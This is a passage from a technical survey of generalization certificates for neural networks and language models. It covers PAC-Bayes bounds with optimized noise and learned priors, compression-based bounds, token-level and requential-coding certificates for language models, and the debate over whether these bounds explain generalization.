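to the divergence. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can stay near its initial value and keep the prior's full noise, so it adds almost nothing. The average over all 471,000 weights is only 0.011 nats.

The noise also only needs to be harmless on average over the training images, not on every input in the ball. Dziugaite and Roy skip the step in Lemma 1 that returns to the noiseless network, and instead bound the error of the randomized predictor itself, which draws new weights for every prediction. This removes the margin and the Lipschitz product from the bound.

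The guarantee therefore does not cover the trained network itself. One could instead take the majority vote of many random draws. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the draws are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the draws' average error. For the smallest network, this guarantees an error of at most 32%.

The result supports the idea that training ends in a large region of weights that work about equally well. With true labels, the original weights stayed well inside the optimized distribution, whereas with random labels the optimization moved them considerably. But the bound explains only part of the network's success, since held-out data gave tighter limits on the error, of about 3%.

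### Learning the prior from part of the data

Much of the remaining KL divergence comes from the distance between the random initial weights and the trained ones. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues reduce this distance in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020) by training the centre of the prior on part of the data, typically half. They then fit the posterior to the whole training set by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, starting from that prior. They compute the certificate only from the examples not used to train the prior, so that the prior is independent of them.

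For a small convolutional network on ten-class MNIST, this lowered the certificate from 21.7% to 1.55%. The randomized predictor's test error was 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70% of the data had a certificate of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight certificates on six data sets.

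These values are close to what held-out data would give because the posterior hardly differs from the prior. In the MNIST example, the KL divergence between them was only a few nats. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) argues that such a bound is little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to the half of the data that the prior did not use. The MNIST result supports this argument. If a single network had the randomized predictor's training error of 1.27% on 30,000 held-out images, the upper bound on its true error would be about 1.45% at the same confidence, slightly better than 1.55%.

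The method still has a practical advantage, because the final predictor can learn from all the data. Choosing between training settings also weakens the guarantee very little if the list is fixed in advance. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that choosing among even 42 million combinations would barely change their certificates.

A better predictor can have a worse certificate, though. For a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a prior trained on half the data, one training objective reduced the test error from the prior's 25.2% to 23.1% but gave a certificate of 37.3%. Another objective gave a certificate of 29.0%, with a test error of 25.4%.

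### Compressing the network

Compression certificates use a prior that favours networks with short files. One fixes the file format before seeing the data and gives a network with a file of $\ell$ bits the prior probability $2^{-\ell}$, so $\ell\ln2$ takes the place of the KL divergence in the bound. If the compressed network makes no training errors, the kl inequality limits its test error to about

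$$1-e^{-\ell\ln2/m}.$$

This formula never reaches 1, however long the file is, so its values are best compared with the error rate of random guessing.

Zhou and colleagues (2018) used standard compression tools to give the first such guarantee for ImageNet. For MNIST, they removed all but 1.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and rounded the rest to 16 values. The resulting file was 8.1 KiB. Adding noise to the remaining weights did little harm, so their values didn't need to be stored exactly. Allowing for this reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB, which is about 51,000 bits, or 0.59 nats per training image. The formula gives 45%, and the reported bound is 46%.

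On ImageNet, they compressed a MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to an effective size of 350 KiB. The bound on its error rate was 96.5%, compared with an error rate of 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Like the bounds in the previous two subsections, this one applies to a randomized network.

Lotfi and colleagues made the files much shorter by changing how the network trains. They write its weights as

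$$w=w^0+Pv,$$

where $w^0$ is the random starting point and $P$ a fixed random matrix that anyone can regenerate from a seed. Training adjusts only the short vector $v$. They round its entries to a few learned values and encode the common values in fewer bits. For MNIST, the best file took 0.38 KB.

The table gives their bounds in per cent, at 95% confidence, along with the values they list for the method of Zhou and colleagues:

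| Data set | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, random start | Pretrained start | Prior learned on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

Pretraining replaces $w^0$ with weights trained on another data set, such as ImageNet for the two CIFAR problems. This is valid if the other data are independent of the training sample, and it shortens the file because less remains to be learned.

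All these certificates, like the compression theorem of Arora and colleagues, apply only to the compressed network. Fresh, unlabeled inputs can extend them to the original network, because its error is at most the compressed network's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. If they disagreed on 3% of 10,000 new digit images, the 11.6% guarantee would become $11.6+3+1.2=15.8\%$ for the original, with 90% confidence, where the 1.2 allows for sampling error in the disagreement rate.

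*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) takes a similar step for language models, adding the measured difference in loss between the original model and a simplified one. It accounts for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality for models fixed in advance, so the difference must be measured on text that neither model was trained on. But with such text, one could also bound the original model's loss directly, if the loss is bounded.

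### Certificates for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among $V$ possible tokens gives a loss of $\ln V$, so a useful bound must be below $\ln V$ rather than below 1.

According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), the first language-model certificates extended the method of Lotfi and colleagues to this kind of loss. Each document counted as one example, and the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) counted tokens instead, which are far more numerous. This allowed milder compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

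*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) refined the token-based bound. Let $D$ be the number of training tokens and $C$ the file length per training token, in nats. Apart from a small term for the failure probability, the bound adds

$$C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C$$

to the training loss, where $\Sigma\ge0$ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token.

Storing every weight in four bits is not enough for a tight bound. Compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, uses about 20 tokens per weight. The stored weights therefore take up $C=4\ln2/20\approx0.14$ nats per training token for a model of any size. For text split into 96 possible characters, the bound then adds at least 1.16 nats to the training loss, compared with a loss of 4.56 nats for uniform random guessing.

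The newest method, *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), avoids storing the weights. It trains a teacher and a student model side by side. The teacher learns from real text, while the student generates candidate texts using a random number generator with a public seed. A selection rule picks candidates so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on these texts, and the file records only which candidates were chosen. Anyone with the file, the seed and the initial student can repeat the training and recover the final student exactly.

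Each choice takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from teacher to student, so the file grows only where the two models disagree. The file's length does not depend directly on the number of weights. Finding the right candidates would take too long to be practical for large batches, but the bound requires only that the file exists. Qiu and colleagues estimate its length by sampling directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

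For models trained on 2 billion characters of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as model size grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With compute-optimal training, the largest of these models had a certified gap of 0.26 nats. The formula implies that its file took less than half a bit per weight. On FineWeb, another web collection, the bounds also tightened with size for models of up to about a billion weights.

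These certificates cover the student, with its predictions mixed slightly with uniform guessing, and not the teacher that learned from real text. The token-based theorem is also narrower than a test on new documents, because it keeps the passages from the training text and averages over the tokens that could have followed each one.

Similar bounds now exist for other ways of adapting language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers searching for a good prompt, and shows why the prior matters. If all prompts are equally likely, a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes 216 nats to encode, and the bound adds 0.33 to the error measured on 1,000 examples. If a prior that favours natural text reduced this to 3 nats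 per token, the bound would add 0.18.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Does it cover the original network? | Are the training data enough? | What does it explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Optimized noise | No, a randomized one | Yes | Good weights fill a large region |
| Learned prior | No, a randomized one | Yes, after splitting them | Only the step from prior to posterior |
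| Compression | No, a compressed one | Yes | The data allow a short description |
| Requential coding | No, the student | Yes | Little information passes from the text to the model |

Held-out data are the best choice for someone who only needs a numerical guarantee and has a few thousand labelled examples available. A learned prior is reasonable when labels are so scarce that every one should be used for training. The other methods give weaker guarantees and are mainly useful as explanations.

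Researchers disagree about whether these bounds explain generalization. Zhang and Louis found that, in the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, the compressed network's training error was large and rose with the size of the training set, closely following its test error. They conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because of this training error, and so measure how good the compression is rather than why the original network generalizes. The MNIST figures are consistent with this. A file of 0.38 KB amounts to about 0.036 nats per training image, so a bound of 11.6% implies that the compressed network misclassifies roughly 4% of its training images, whereas ordinary networks fit them almost perfectly.

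Zhang and Louis also object that the KL term stays almost constant as the training set grows, and so does not reflect how much there is to learn. This objection is weaker because the file length is roughly the number of entries in $v$ times the bits per entry. It can hardly change when the number of entries is fixed, but Lotfi and colleagues choose that number separately for each problem.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that compressibility itself explains generalization. Real data have structure, and networks that exploit it have short descriptions. When they shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the networks that fitted the shuffled labels no longer compressed, and every error bound rose to 100%. Shuffling the pixels removed the advantage of convolutional networks over fully connected ones of the same size, in the bounds and in actual performance. The bounds were also nearly the same whether networks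 were trained on small random batches or on the full data set at every step (74.7% and 75.3% on CIFAR-10), which suggests that noisy updates are not essential for generalization.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that networks which do much better on their training examples than on new ones can only be compressed so far on average, because they must carry information about which examples they were trained on. In their experiments, networks trained on partly random labels lost accuracy sooner under heavy pruning, although even those trained on completely random labels could have half their weights pruned without harm.

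I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves open why training finds compressible networks.

The 2022 compression bounds favoured smaller networks, even though larger ones tend to generalize better. Requential coding removes this conflict for language models. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models compressed to smaller files than smaller models with the same loss, but they caution that part of this advantage may come from the extra computation that larger models bring to the compression.
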